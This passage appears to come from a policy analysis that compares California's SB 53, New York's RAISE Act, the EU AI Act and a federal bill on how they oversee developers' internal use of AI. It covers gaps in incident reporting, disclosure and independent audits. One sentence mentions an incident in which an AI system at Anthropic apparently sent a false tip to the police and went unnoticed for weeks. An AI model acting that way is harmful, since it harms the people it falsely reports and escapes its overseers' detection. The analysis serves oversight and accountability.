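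| Law | How it reaches internal use | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | No definition of "extensive" internal use, no independent verification |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, registration of developers | The same gaps, no protection for whistleblowers, applies only in New York |
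| EU AI Act and code of practice | Can cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use | Detailed model reports due only when a model goes on the market |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US federal bill) | Regulators could ask for code, data and model weights | No means of enforcement unless the company releases the system |

California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine the companies that provide these models. The federal bill, introduced in September 2025, was still a proposal in January 2026.

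Incident-reporting deadlines are less demanding than they look because they start only when a company discovers the incident. They would not have applied to Anthropic's false tip to the police in the weeks before anyone noticed it. A company with poor detection has fewer incidents to report, so a regulator could mistake it for a safe company.

Quarterly summaries can also become outdated, because a developer can retrain an internal model or widen its permissions at any time. Neither state law defines which changes require a new disclosure between reports. The EU requires a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, but the developer decides what counts as material. Staff who are too confident in a model will probably count fewer changes as material.

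The EU's rules also exempt systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. The exemption is narrow, but its boundary matters at an AI developer, where the same coding agent may help with a research experiment and change a commercial product.

The code of practice does the most to address reporting lines. Companies that sign it must assign responsibility for checking their risk management and report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but they can still choose who does the checking. OpenAI describes its compliance with the law in its *Frontier Governance Framework* and keeps its Preparedness Framework as a separate, voluntary policy that sometimes goes further. OpenAI can therefore relax those additional commitments without breaking the law.

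None of these laws provides for routine inspections like the ones that reduced injuries in California's workplaces. Illinois may come closest with a bill that would require outside audits of model safety. CIO Dive reported in late May 2026 that the bill was awaiting the governor's signature. It could provide the independent verification that California and New York lack, but the pollution audits in Gujarat suggest that its effectiveness would depend heavily on who chose the auditors and who paid them.
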